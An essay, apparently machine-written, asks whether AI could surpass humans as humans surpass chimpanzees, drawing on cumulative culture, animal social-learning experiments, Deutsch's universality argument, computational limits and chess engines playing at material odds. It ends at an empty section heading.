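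Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model and its application. They argued that foragers learn many skills from their parents, and that population size makes no difference in simulations where everyone copies a parent. They also held that bone points are the only artifact the Tasmanians definitely stopped making. Making a bone point takes little more than breaking a bone and grinding the end, and the Tasmanians went on making baskets and bark canoes, which are harder. The paper found eight studies that had compared population size with at least one other explanation for complex culture. Only two linked complexity to population size, and four linked it to environmental risk alone.

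Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answered the first objection well in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016). If people copy the best expert only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *p*. Skill then changes more slowly, but the threshold stays the same. Population size stops mattering only when *p* is exactly zero. They also cited evidence that foragers learn from their parents at first and later switch to more skilful teachers.

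Their answer to the negative studies is less satisfying. They say the number of people who share knowledge is what matters, and a census of one group can miss its contacts with others. That is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test until someone measures those contacts. They leave the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and say that little depends on it.

Laboratory studies offer more direct support. In some, chains of volunteers make paper aeroplanes or baskets, each learning from those before. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024), designs improve more when people can teach or talk, and when groups are larger or partly connected. So population size can affect how knowledge builds up, but whether it explains what happened in Tasmania remains doubtful. In some of the studies, volunteers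 also improved a design by copying whatever had succeeded, without understanding why it worked, so culture can evidently make a group more capable even when no one in it understands more.

### Three million years of tools

Stone tools provide the longest record for dating when human knowledge began to accumulate. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps in making each kind of tool. Their sample covered 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million years*.

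To estimate how complex a tool can get without accumulated knowledge, Paige and Perreault looked at tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, and at experiments in which beginners chipped stone or flakes came off at random. Those tools took between one and six steps to make. The tools of human ancestors took only two to four steps until 1.8 million years ago, then four to seven, and five to 18 after about 600,000 years ago, according to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Paige and Perreault concluded that human ancestors relied on cumulative culture by 600,000 years ago at the latest, which may be before the ancestors of modern humans and Neanderthals separated.

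Accumulation could have started earlier, in objects made from materials that rot. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) notes that even today, some African foragers make few things that would survive for archaeologists to find in the distant future. Colagè and d'Errico instead asked what kind of teaching each of 103 prehistoric practices would have required. They also arrived at 600,000 years ago, as the date by which some form of deliberate explanation had begun at the latest, perhaps with gestures and speech. They put the tipping point for modern language between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. These dates depend on modern archaeologists' judgements of how hard each technique would have been to learn.

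The early record shows that a craft can last a very long time without improving much. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in time between early African sites long enough to suggest that toolmakers ever lost the craft. They may have taught it to one another for a million years and added almost nothing, or each generation may have partly rediscovered it, which is plausible because the tools took few steps to make.

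The largest gains in human ability came long after the biological changes that made them possible. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* roughly dates *Homo sapiens* to 200,000 years ago, farming to 12,000 years ago and writing to 5,000 years ago. By these dates, people lived without farming for 94% of the species' history and without writing for more than 97% of it. An observer who judged them 50,000 years ago by what they had built would have had no reason to expect physics. Farming later fed more people, who could invent and preserve more techniques, but the gains still took thousands of years.

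### Animals that learn what they could not invent

Two experiments published in March 2024 challenged many researchers' belief that only humans could learn from others what they could not work out alone.

*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a box that a bee could open only by pushing a blue tab aside and then pushing a red one. Only the second push gave a reward, a drop of sugar solution. Three colonies had access to the boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened one. Even the bees being trained as demonstrators learned only after the experimenters temporarily put a reward under the blue tab. The experimenters then paired demonstrators with 15 untrained bees, and five of these learned to open the box without ever getting a reward for the first push.

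Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None did this in three months, even though about 75 balls lay nearby. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups, after which 14 others learned the skill. All 14 had watched at least nine successful attempts, though another chimpanzee watched 289 and never learned.

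These animals met one condition for cumulative culture but did not produce it. Humans supplied the original invention in both experiments, and no animal added an improvement that others then copied. Chimpanzees also seem limited in what they can learn from others. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* (2023), four chimpanzees took six kinds of social learning test, and none learned to make sharp stone tools and cut with them.

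Morgan and Feldman (2024) argue in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. Humpback whale songs grow more complex over time and spread between groups. A young leafcutter queen starts a new colony with a mouthful of her mother's fungus, and after millions of years the ants' fungus differs genetically from its wild relatives. The ants are a weak example, since the fungus has changed rather than anything the ants know. But Morgan and Feldman mainly argue that animal traditions eventually stop developing, while human culture can continue to develop.

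They suspect that the reason is how humans plan. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan gives the example of making breakfast for his sons. He has to fetch the pots, combine the ingredients, cook and serve, and each of these goals has its own steps in a certain order. Animals may be unable to imagine long sequences or goals within goals, which would limit what their cultures can contain, however well they copy. If this is right, Henrich's threshold is only part of the explanation. Individuals also had to be able to keep a complicated procedure in mind, much as Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory of information capacity would suggest.

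### Could it happen a second time?

Vinding claims that the human leap cannot recur because it involved two "zero-to-one" differences. Humans went from having no symbolic language to having one that can express physics, and from no accumulating technology to a great deal of it. Biologists could discover evolution by natural selection only once, and have only refined the theory since. Physicists already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a better mind could improve the predictions but could not repeat the step from no physics to some.

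The animal evidence suggests that other species did not start quite from zero, but this does little to weaken Vinding's argument, since their traditions never led to anything like science. A more serious problem is that even if a step cannot be repeated, others like it may follow. Vinding counts two such steps. People who had language but no accumulating technology could have argued, as he does, that the great transition was behind them.

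He also quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who points out that people can already calculate how much computing a machine built around a star could do. No chimpanzee knows anything comparable about humans. But people could know how much a machine can compute and still know very little about what it has worked out.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the human leap had a cause that is absent from AI. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), he addresses the fear of a "sharp left turn", a sudden surge in AI abilities that outpaces safety methods. In most species, he argues, an animal passes on its genes, but nearly everything it learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the species' genes once. If culture preserved just one ten-thousandth of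 what each generation learns, knowledge would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. In his account, the human leap did not require a sudden improvement in brains, because culture began to preserve some of the learning that had previously been lost.

AI developers spend most of their computing power on one large model, instead of training millions of small ones, deleting them and keeping only a slight change to the design. Pope therefore sees no wasted learning that AI could start to keep, and concludes that human evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI progress.

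His arithmetic is loose, because a change in one brain and a generation of natural selection are not comparable units, and the ten-thousandth is an assumption. But even if the figure is a thousand times too high, culture would still be 100 times faster. A better objection is that he mainly considers training. When an AI system solves a problem for a user, that learning is also lost unless someone stores the solution or trains a later model on it, and nobody knows how much AI would gain from saving it.

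Pope acknowledges that AI could improve very quickly by contributing to AI research or by collecting its own data, for example through rapid cycles of biological experiments. But he expects a smaller relative jump than humans got from culture, because neither route would suddenly introduce a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the previous one.

Commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* disagree about whether speed alone could amount to a new divide. One notes that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while an AI might copy itself in minutes, and discoveries would not take decades to spread between fields. Another imagines being awake only one day a month while everyone else lives normally, and expects to be overwhelmed within a few waking days. A third thinks a species either accumulates culture or does not, so AI could be faster than humans but not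 different in kind.

Speed alone would not create a gap in understanding. The person who wakes once a month could understand any discovery given enough time to study it. But they would never catch up with current knowledge, and would lose most contests with people who had it, as a Stone Age band would lose to a modern army. If AI accumulated knowledge much faster than people do, it could gain similar power over them.

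More accurate copying might let AI systems build up skills that no human population could, which speed alone would not. By Henrich's equation, eight billion people learning a craft from each other could sustain it only if its α/β were no higher than about 23. A craft with a ratio of 30 would need six trillion learners, far more people than have ever lived. AI systems that lost less in copying would have a lower ratio for the same craft, so they would need fewer learners to sustain it.

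This applies the equation well beyond its purpose, which was to describe crafts that people learn by watching. Writing also already helps humans copy more accurately. Even with perfect copying, AI systems would still need some source of new ideas, because average skill never changes if α and β are both zero.

People might be able to learn a skill from an AI even if no human society could sustain it. Five of the 15 bumblebees learned from a demonstrator what whole colonies had failed to discover. The other ten never learned it, despite spending up to 13 hours with a demonstrator.

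## Universal computation: the argument that no second threshold exists

The ten bumblebees that never learned to open the box may have needed more time, or the task may have been beyond them. The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, argues that humans can understand anything that any other mind can, however advanced, given enough time and memory. He starts from a result in the theory of computation that all computers above a fairly low threshold can do the same things.

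### One machine that can imitate all the others

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a paper tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol in one square and looks up what to do in a fixed table of rules. A rule can make it write a symbol, move one square along, stop, or switch to a different state, which changes the rules that apply next. To add one to a number written as a row of strokes, the machine needs two rules: if the square holds a stroke, it moves right, and if the square is blank, it writes a stroke and stops. Turing argued that with a long enough table, such a machine could do anything a clerk can do by following fixed instructions with pencil and paper.

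A table of rules can be written as a string of symbols, so it fits on a tape. Turing designed a universal machine, which reads another machine's table from its tape and carries it out, returning to the table after every step. To imitate a more complicated machine, it needs a longer tape and more time, but no new parts. A phone that runs games written for an old console works in much the same way.

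Any two universal computers can imitate each other, so they can compute the same things and differ only in speed and memory. A pocket calculator that can only add and multiply is not universal. A machine that can store instructions and choose between them according to its earlier results is universal, and there is no higher level of computing for it to reach. Quantum computers are much faster on some problems, but an ordinary computer could solve the same problems eventually.

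In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch calls this kind of change a jump to universality, and gives number systems as another example. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers grow, whereas ten digits are enough to write every whole number. Another notation might be shorter, but it can't express any whole number that digits can't. A system can still be universal for one purpose and not for another, since strings of digits can't express fractions or negative numbers without another sign. Anyone who claims that human minds are universal therefore has to specify for what purpose.

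There are problems that no computer can solve. Suppose a program, H, could examine any program and its input and always determine correctly whether the program would eventually stop. A second program, D, could then take a program's text and use H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "yes", D runs forever, and if H outputs "no", D stops. So when D is given its own text, it runs forever if H's output is that D stops, and stops if H's output is that D runs forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. The proof assumes nothing about how capable H is, so it applies to a superintelligence as much as to a phone.

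### From computers to minds

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that the brain is universal hardware because a person can follow the rules of a Turing machine. If another mind is faster or remembers more, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking or enlarge their memory. On software, he holds that humans are universal explainers. They can guess why something happens, criticise the guess and improve it, and he thinks this process can reach any explanation that any other mind could reach. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker*, Pinker states the principle behind this argument, that people with the right knowledge can solve any problem unless a law of nature forbids it.

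The claim about software does not follow from the claim about hardware, because a mind running on universal hardware may still be unable to explain everything. Deutsch himself guesses that a chimpanzee's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. If he is right, chimpanzees already have suitable hardware, yet none of them can learn physics.

He gave another reason for the claim about software in *David Deutsch*, a 2025 episode of Sana's podcast. He compared belief in realms closed to human knowledge with the belief that gods keep people off the top of Mount Olympus. The comparison is inadequate, because physics is closed to chimpanzees without being supernatural. Deutsch could answer that humans can explain things, that chimpanzees cannot, and that no mind can have this ability only in part. His case then depends on whether the ability to explain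 is all or nothing.

Patel challenged this with the example of a cat that worked out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle. Deutsch attributed the behavior to the cat's genes, which he said contain a program sophisticated enough to work in places no cat has seen before. He said that telling a story about a wolf takes far less programming but does take creativity. His explanation may be right about cats, but it is harder to apply to the chimpanzees that changed their minds when experimenters undermined an earlier clue, because the chimpanzees seemed to keep track of why they believed something.

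Differences between people raise the same difficulty. Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, and asked whether they could understand quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage. He thought they lacked the surrounding culture and a strong enough wish to acquire it, like an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never put in the work. Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart are strongly correlated, at 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adults might respond similarly to some unknown trait that such twins share, which is possible, but he had no evidence for it. If healthy people do differ in which explanations they can ever grasp, it would be a strange coincidence if the most able had reached the highest level possible for any mind.

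Deutsch's view implies that a program that acquired the ability to explain would jump to the human level, and that there would be no second jump, because nothing lies above that level except more speed and memory. He thinks such an AI would simply be a person. If it ran on a fast computer, humans could use fast computers too.

If Deutsch is right, a mind could cross the threshold and show no large jump in ability for a very long time. He told Sana that *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals must already have been able to create explanations, because genes alone could not have produced their tools. In his account, the ability evolved because it helped people work out what others were doing and copy it, and for hundreds of thousands of years they hardly ever used it to improve anything. This fits the record of stone tools, which changed slowly, but it also makes the theory difficult to test against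 that record.

### What Deutsch has said about AI since 2025

According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch on September 24, 2025, whether a future model, GPT-8, would convince him that it had general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so and why it had chosen that problem. Quantum gravity is the problem of reconciling Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. He argued that human thinking consists mainly of choosing what to pursue, and that people recognise each other as intelligent through the stories they tell about those choices, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

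Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* objected that a model could manage this without mastering many other subjects. On Deutsch's view, that should not matter, because a program that could create one such explanation would have the general ability and could learn the rest.

He did not expect a model to pass soon. In Colwell's profile *David Deutsch* (December 2025), he said that AI companies were nowhere near AGI and that large language models were not the way to reach it. He had told Sana that the models were very useful and perhaps doubled his writing speed. But he also said that the first sign of AGI would be a published theory of what general intelligence is, not anything a machine did. This is hard to reconcile with his answer to Altman, in which a machine's achievement and its account of that achievement would be enough.

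His distinction became harder to apply the following year. In May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, and hundreds of other solutions had followed by October, according to De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. These results don't meet his standard by themselves, because he also wants the system to have its own reasons for choosing a problem. But he still has to accept either that AI systems have begun to create explanations without the theory he was waiting for, or that solving famous open problems in mathematics requires less ability to create explanations than mathematicians supposed.

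### Hanson's reply about goldfish

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion without any theory of computation. He was responding to the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. In the passage Vinding quotes, he argues that one mind can understand the general nature of another if it can think abstractly at all and knows enough about minds. Goldfish seem unable to think abstractly, but humans can, and they can draw on computer science, neuroscience and studies of animal behaviour to understand much about minds more capable than their own.

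Naam extends his argument about machines built around stars to networks of such machines. The speed of light would delay messages between the stars, and finite resources would probably lead to competition.

These are good reasons to reject the goldfish comparison, but knowing the general nature of a mind is not enough to predict what it will do. One of Deutsch's hosts at Sana observed, and Deutsch agreed, that people can predict the sun billions of years ahead but cannot predict humanity, because humanity's future depends on knowledge that nobody has created yet. The same must hold for an AI that creates knowledge, even if people understand its general nature as well as Hanson expects.

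### Running a language model by hand

A language model writes one fragment at a time, each a short word or part of a longer one. To choose the next fragment, it multiplies and adds long lists of numbers in a fixed order. A model that uses 500 billion parameters for each fragment performs about two operations per parameter, or 10¹² per fragment. Each operation is ordinary arithmetic, so a person could do the whole calculation on paper.

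A person doing one operation per second without a break would need 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years, for each fragment. If they had started at the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, they would have finished about 435,000 fragments by now, enough text for three or four novels.

Even a gap this large is one of degree, because enough people working together could close it. Eight billion people, each doing one operation per second, would need 125 seconds per fragment if they could pass results to each other instantly and never had to wait. No real crowd could work like that, but the estimate shows that the difficulty is organisation. One person would still need 32,000 years per fragment, so being able to match the model in principle would not help them compete with it for work or in a war.

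The person doing the arithmetic also probably wouldn't understand the result. If the model were writing in Chinese, someone who reads no Chinese could produce fluent answers to questions they couldn't read. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with his Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that computers don't understand anything either. Many philosophers reject that conclusion and say the whole system, including the rulebook and the notes, might understand Chinese, though they can still agree that the man doesn't.

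Deutsch has had a milder version of this experience. He told Sana that he can work through Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, line by line and prove that it works, but has no intuition of why it does. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a practical test of the same distinction between verifying a result and understanding it. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to give people insight and that AI proofs have not done so.

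A defender of Deutsch could answer that carrying out a computation is different from explaining it. People who had run the model by hand could go on to study it, and might in time explain why it writes what it writes. That reply is fair, but anyone who makes it can no longer use the theory of computation as evidence about understanding, because Turing's result guarantees only that people can carry out the steps. Whether they could ever explain the steps depends on Deutsch's separate claim about human software.

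### Limited memory and limited time

Turing's universal machine has an endless tape, which no brain or computer has, so strictly speaking nothing physical is universal. The length of program a mind can run is limited, and an AI's limit could be much higher than a human's. Deutsch told Sana that pencil and paper, or a computer, solves the problem of limited memory.

That answer works for storage, but people also have to bring what they stored back into their heads, where they can hold only about seven items at once. Mathematicians cope by compressing. After proving an intermediate result over fifty pages, they can use it as a single item in the next argument. This works when a subject divides into parts that can each be summed up briefly. But suppose an explanation depended on how 50 parts all affected each other, with no useful way to group them. Those parts form 1,225 pairs, and a person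 holding seven parts in mind would see only 21 of those pairs at once. With enough paper, they could check every pair and still never see how the whole worked, while a mind that could hold all 50 parts might see it immediately.

Nobody knows whether important truths of this kind exist. *The nature of properly human mathematics* (2022) sensibly suggests that finding the natural limits of mathematics requires estimating the complexity of the subject as well as the abilities of the people who study it. Physics has been surprisingly easy to compress into a few equations that cover an enormous range of events. Economies, living cells and the inner workings of large AI models may be harder to compress.

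Deutsch also sets aside limits on time. He acknowledges that people could not solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, within the age of the universe. But a program could produce every possible string of characters in order of length and use a proof checker to test each one. Given unlimited time, it would find every proof that any mathematician could ever write, although it understands nothing. With 30 characters to choose from, it would have to try about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ strings to cover every proof just 100 characters long. If unlimited time makes this program the equal of the best mathematician, then a comparison that ignores time leaves out most of what people mean by intelligence.

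Working too slowly can also prevent people from solving a problem at all. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) points out that people may have to solve some problems to preserve the conditions that let them keep solving problems. If a threat would destroy a civilization in 50 years and understanding it would take 500, the civilization would never understand it.

Computational complexity, or how the work a problem requires grows with its size, also limits a faster mind. Suppose the time a problem takes doubles with each item added to it. A computer a million times faster could then handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because doubling 20 times multiplies the work by about a million. If the time grew with the cube of the number of items instead, the same computer could handle 100 times as many. So on the hardest problems, an AI with far more computing power might do only slightly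 better than humans.

A better method can make a much larger difference than speed. Computer scientists have long worked with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size, whatever method is used. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it among AI's recent results. A mind that found such shortcuts first could gain a very large lead in ability. But a shortcut is a set of instructions that people could follow once they had it, just as some bees learned from a demonstrator what their colonies had failed to discover.

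### Ideas that no human could form

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks some truths are permanently out of human reach. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if none of its ways of forming concepts could lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys are closed to theories about electrons, and he sees no reason why humans should be the first animals without such limits. His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. People know consciousness only by introspection and the brain only by observation, and neither method reveals both. The connection between the two may have a natural explanation that human minds cannot reach.

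Deutsch told Patel that the astronomer Martin Rees holds a similar view about physics. Rees thinks that just as apes cannot comprehend quantum mechanics, humans might never comprehend something beyond it that aliens could, however much extra hardware humans added. Deutsch replied that any special organ for such concepts would have to work by sending signals to the rest of the brain. He argued that an artificial device could compute the same signals, so people without the organ could add the device.

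If this works, it shows only that a modified human could understand what the alien does. Patel doubted that people could expand their brains so easily, and nobody can do it today. By the same reasoning, a chimpanzee with enough added parts could learn physics, but few people would say this closes the divide between humans and chimpanzees.

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), the philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry give a better answer to McGinn, because it relies on tools people already have. They distinguish an accurate theory of something from an intuitive feel for it. Nobody can picture a space with ten dimensions, but mathematicians describe such spaces exactly and prove theorems about them. There is probably a great deal that unaided brains cannot grasp, but people think with the help of writing, mathematics, instruments and each other, and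 it is hard to find a fixed limit to what they can represent with that help.

This is strong evidence against comparisons with monkeys, which have no such tools, but it does not rule out a gap in understanding. If human minds can represent something only through symbols, a mind that grasped it as easily as people grasp the layout of a room would notice connections that people miss. Physicists may already be in this position with quantum mechanics, since they can calculate with it but disagree about what it means.

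In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), the physicist David Wolpert observes that all human mathematics and science consists of finite strings of symbols and ultimately grew out of human language. A single-celled organism can't ask what mathematics is, let alone answer. Wolpert wonders whether there are likewise questions people will never ask because their language cannot express them. It may be no coincidence that the universe seems describable in the same form that human language takes.

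Deutsch would reply that finite strings of symbols can describe any computation. That is true, but it doesn't show that everything worth understanding is a computation. Similarly, being able to write every whole number doesn't help with fractions until someone thinks of them. But Wolpert's worry is very difficult to test, because if there were ideas that people could not form, the world would look to them much as it does now.

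AI might eventually provide some evidence that there are things humans can't understand. Suppose a system reliably predicted some class of events for years, and the best scientists, with unlimited access to the system and all the help it could give them, couldn't work out how. That would be the first reason, other than an analogy with animals, to suspect such a limit. It wouldn't be proof, since the scientists might need another century.

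### Intelligence on a continuous scale

The Legg–Hutter score offers a different way to look for a second threshold. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among Genewein's colleagues on the DeepMind report, proposed it in 2007 as a weighted sum of an agent's results on every task that a computer could pose:

score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

*V* is the agent's expected reward on a task, from zero to one. *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the task. A task with a 10-bit description therefore has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about one millionth.

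AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hutter designed, has the highest possible weighted average score, though specialised agents can beat it on particular tasks. It starts by treating every computable world as possible and simpler worlds as more probable, then adjusts the probabilities after each observation. It chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward across all these worlds.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider every possible program, including those that never stop, and no general method can tell which ones those are. According to Genewein and colleagues, computers can approximate it more and more closely, but brute-force methods need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

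AIXI differs in kind from a human mind because it computes things no universal machine can. But it differs from every possible AI in the same way, if a computer could in principle simulate any physical process. The physicist Roger Penrose disputes that condition, suggesting that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer could simulate. If he is right, Deutsch's premise about hardware is false, but that would favour brains over computers.

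The lack of any natural break between the simplest agent and AIXI seems to support Deutsch. However, systems can still move along a smooth scale in jumps. Genewein and colleagues note that the score rises smoothly with computing power only if the algorithms are ideal, and that real systems can progress unevenly.

The score can also barely change when an AI makes a jump that everyone would notice. Suppose physics consisted of a thousand tasks, each with a 40-bit description. Each task would have a weight of about one trillionth, so an AI that went overnight from failing all of them to mastering them would raise its score by less than a billionth. And a smooth curve can be extremely steep, like the number of neutrons in a reactor just below its critical point.

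### Physical limits on any mind

Even the most advanced mind would have to obey physics. Genewein and colleagues list several limits that would apply, including the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase information. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth's surface, so a mind spread across the planet could not act as a single unit any faster than that. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. A data centre that uses a billion watts at the same temperature has a limit 50 million times higher, which is a huge advantage, but one of quantity.

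The time that experiments take is another limit. Deutsch gave Sana the example of a satellite that needs three years to collect its data, however fast anyone thinks. Pure mathematics has no such delays, so a faster mind could surpass humans there sooner than in biology or medicine, where it would often have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. Genewein and colleagues add that it is hard to tell from the known limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing or simulating a complete human brain.

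## Chess, Go, forecasting and persuasion: how far the best humans can be beaten

Physics allows minds far more capable than ours, but on a particular task the ceiling, meaning the best performance any system could reach, may be close to human level. No intelligence can beat a careful ten-year-old at tic-tac-toe, because correct play guarantees at least a draw. If most important tasks were like that, a superintelligence would be faster and cheaper than people but hardly any better. Chess is a good place to start because computers have beaten the best humans at it since 1997 and players have an agreed way to measure the difference.

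### Elo ratings and the width of the human range

The Elo system gives each chess player a rating. If one player is rated *d* points below another, the weaker player can expect this share of the points, with one point for a win and half for a draw:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Players with equal ratings expect half the points each. A gap of 400 points makes the odds ten to one, so the weaker player expects one point in 11 games. A gap of 700 points makes the odds about 56 to one (10^1.75), so the weaker player expects about one point in 57 games, or 1.7% of the available points.

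Yudkowsky has long argued that people exaggerate the difference in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein. He puts the two almost together on a scale that includes other animals and possible machines, so AI that matched the village idiot would soon pass Einstein. Vinding quotes a version of this scale with rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the village idiot at 90 and Einstein at 100. On that scale, future AI might score hundreds of points more.

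In chess, by contrast, the range of human skill is much wider than the gap between the best human and perfect play. A beginner is rated around 300, and the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would be rated about 3,600. On these figures, the human range covers nearly 2,600 points, and only about 700 remain above it. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion, while their computing power grew about a millionfold.

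The figure of 3,600 may be out of date. RamaChess' *Stockfish 18 vs Lc0* (2025), a page on a hobby site, lists the engine Stockfish 18 at 4,060 and Leela Chess Zero at 4,026. These ratings probably aren't on the human scale, because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, and the site doesn't name the rating list it used. If they were, Carlsen at his peak could expect about one point in 880 games against Stockfish. Elo also becomes less informative near the top. Chess is probably a draw with correct play, so two nearly perfect players would draw almost every game and have similar ratings, even if one saw much further ahead. The engines have not reached that point. The Spectator Australia describes a game in which Stockfish evaluated a position as an almost certain win for White, while Leela had found a resource that Stockfish had missed.

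A larger problem with Vinding's comparison is that chess ratings measure training as well as talent. Most people rated 300 have barely learned the game, and many could gain a thousand points with practice. Yudkowsky was comparing brains, so the wide range of chess ratings doesn't refute him. But the range shows that a task can have many levels of skill between an untrained human and the best human, and AI may have to pass through all of them.

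*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015), written for the research group AI Impacts, argues that a small improvement in design would not necessarily carry AI from the bottom of the human range to the top, even though all human brains have nearly the same design. This rejects an inference that Yudkowsky's picture invites. Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix, but designing a rocket car from scratch could take two centuries. Someone whose homemade car is nearly as fast as the slowest rocket car may therefore not overtake the rest soon. Similarly, if harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, the least able humans have a faulty copy of a very good design, whereas AI developers have no such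 design to repair.

Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet nobody expected AI to reach human level soon after it surpassed dead people. A commenter objected that electrical activity is surely what matters, and dead brains have none. Grace replied that this was her point, since brains can look alike and still differ in ways that matter.

Her argument removes one reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that AI will cross it slowly. The best Go programs still played like strong amateurs in the early 2010s, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history.

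### Chess with a missing rook

No human has a realistic chance against a modern chess engine in an even game, but matches in which the engine starts with fewer pieces can measure its advantage in material. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on the ideas behind AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Volunteers have adapted Leela to play from positions that would normally be lost. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these bots on his home computers, estimates that starting without a knight is about 3 times as large a handicap as starting without a particular pawn. He puts the handicap at about 4 times for a rook and 8 times for the queen.

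Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a test at classical speed, with 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds per move. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. In the 31 games it started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. That is a score of 71%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of 155 points. Its opponents' average rating was 2,166, so Leela performed at 2,321 with a rook missing. Most of the opponents were between 12 and 23 years old and may have been stronger than their ratings.

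Faster games favor the engine much more. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the results of three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela started without its queen, and its opponent without a knight. The first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games would win a $300 prize.

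| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Speed | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | Players averaging 2,166 | Classical | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook | World top-50 grandmasters averaging 2,714 | Mostly blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (even faster) | Drew |

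Xiong was the only player to win the queen-for-knight prize, although several other grandmasters tried. He had lost more games than he won on his first day, and he said that many earlier games against the bot that plays without a queen had helped.

Playing without a rook, Leela had a performance rating of 2,909 in blitz and 2,321 in classical games. Kaufman concludes that time to think is worth about 600 rating points to strong human players in these games. He estimates that at classical speed, a human rated about 2,400 would be an even match for Leela without a rook, and one rated about 2,600 would be an even match for it without a knight. The world's best players are rated well above 2,600, so they should beat Leela if it gives up a knight and they have enough time.

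The divide between humans and chimpanzees is different, because no number of extra pieces would help a chimpanzee win at chess. People understand the game well enough to beat an engine with a large head start, so the gap in power depends on what each side starts with. Keeping a head start is still hard. By Stockfish's measure, nobody in Jerusalem won with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Leela kept positions complicated until its opponents made a serious mistake.

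### Learning from AlphaZero and AlphaGo

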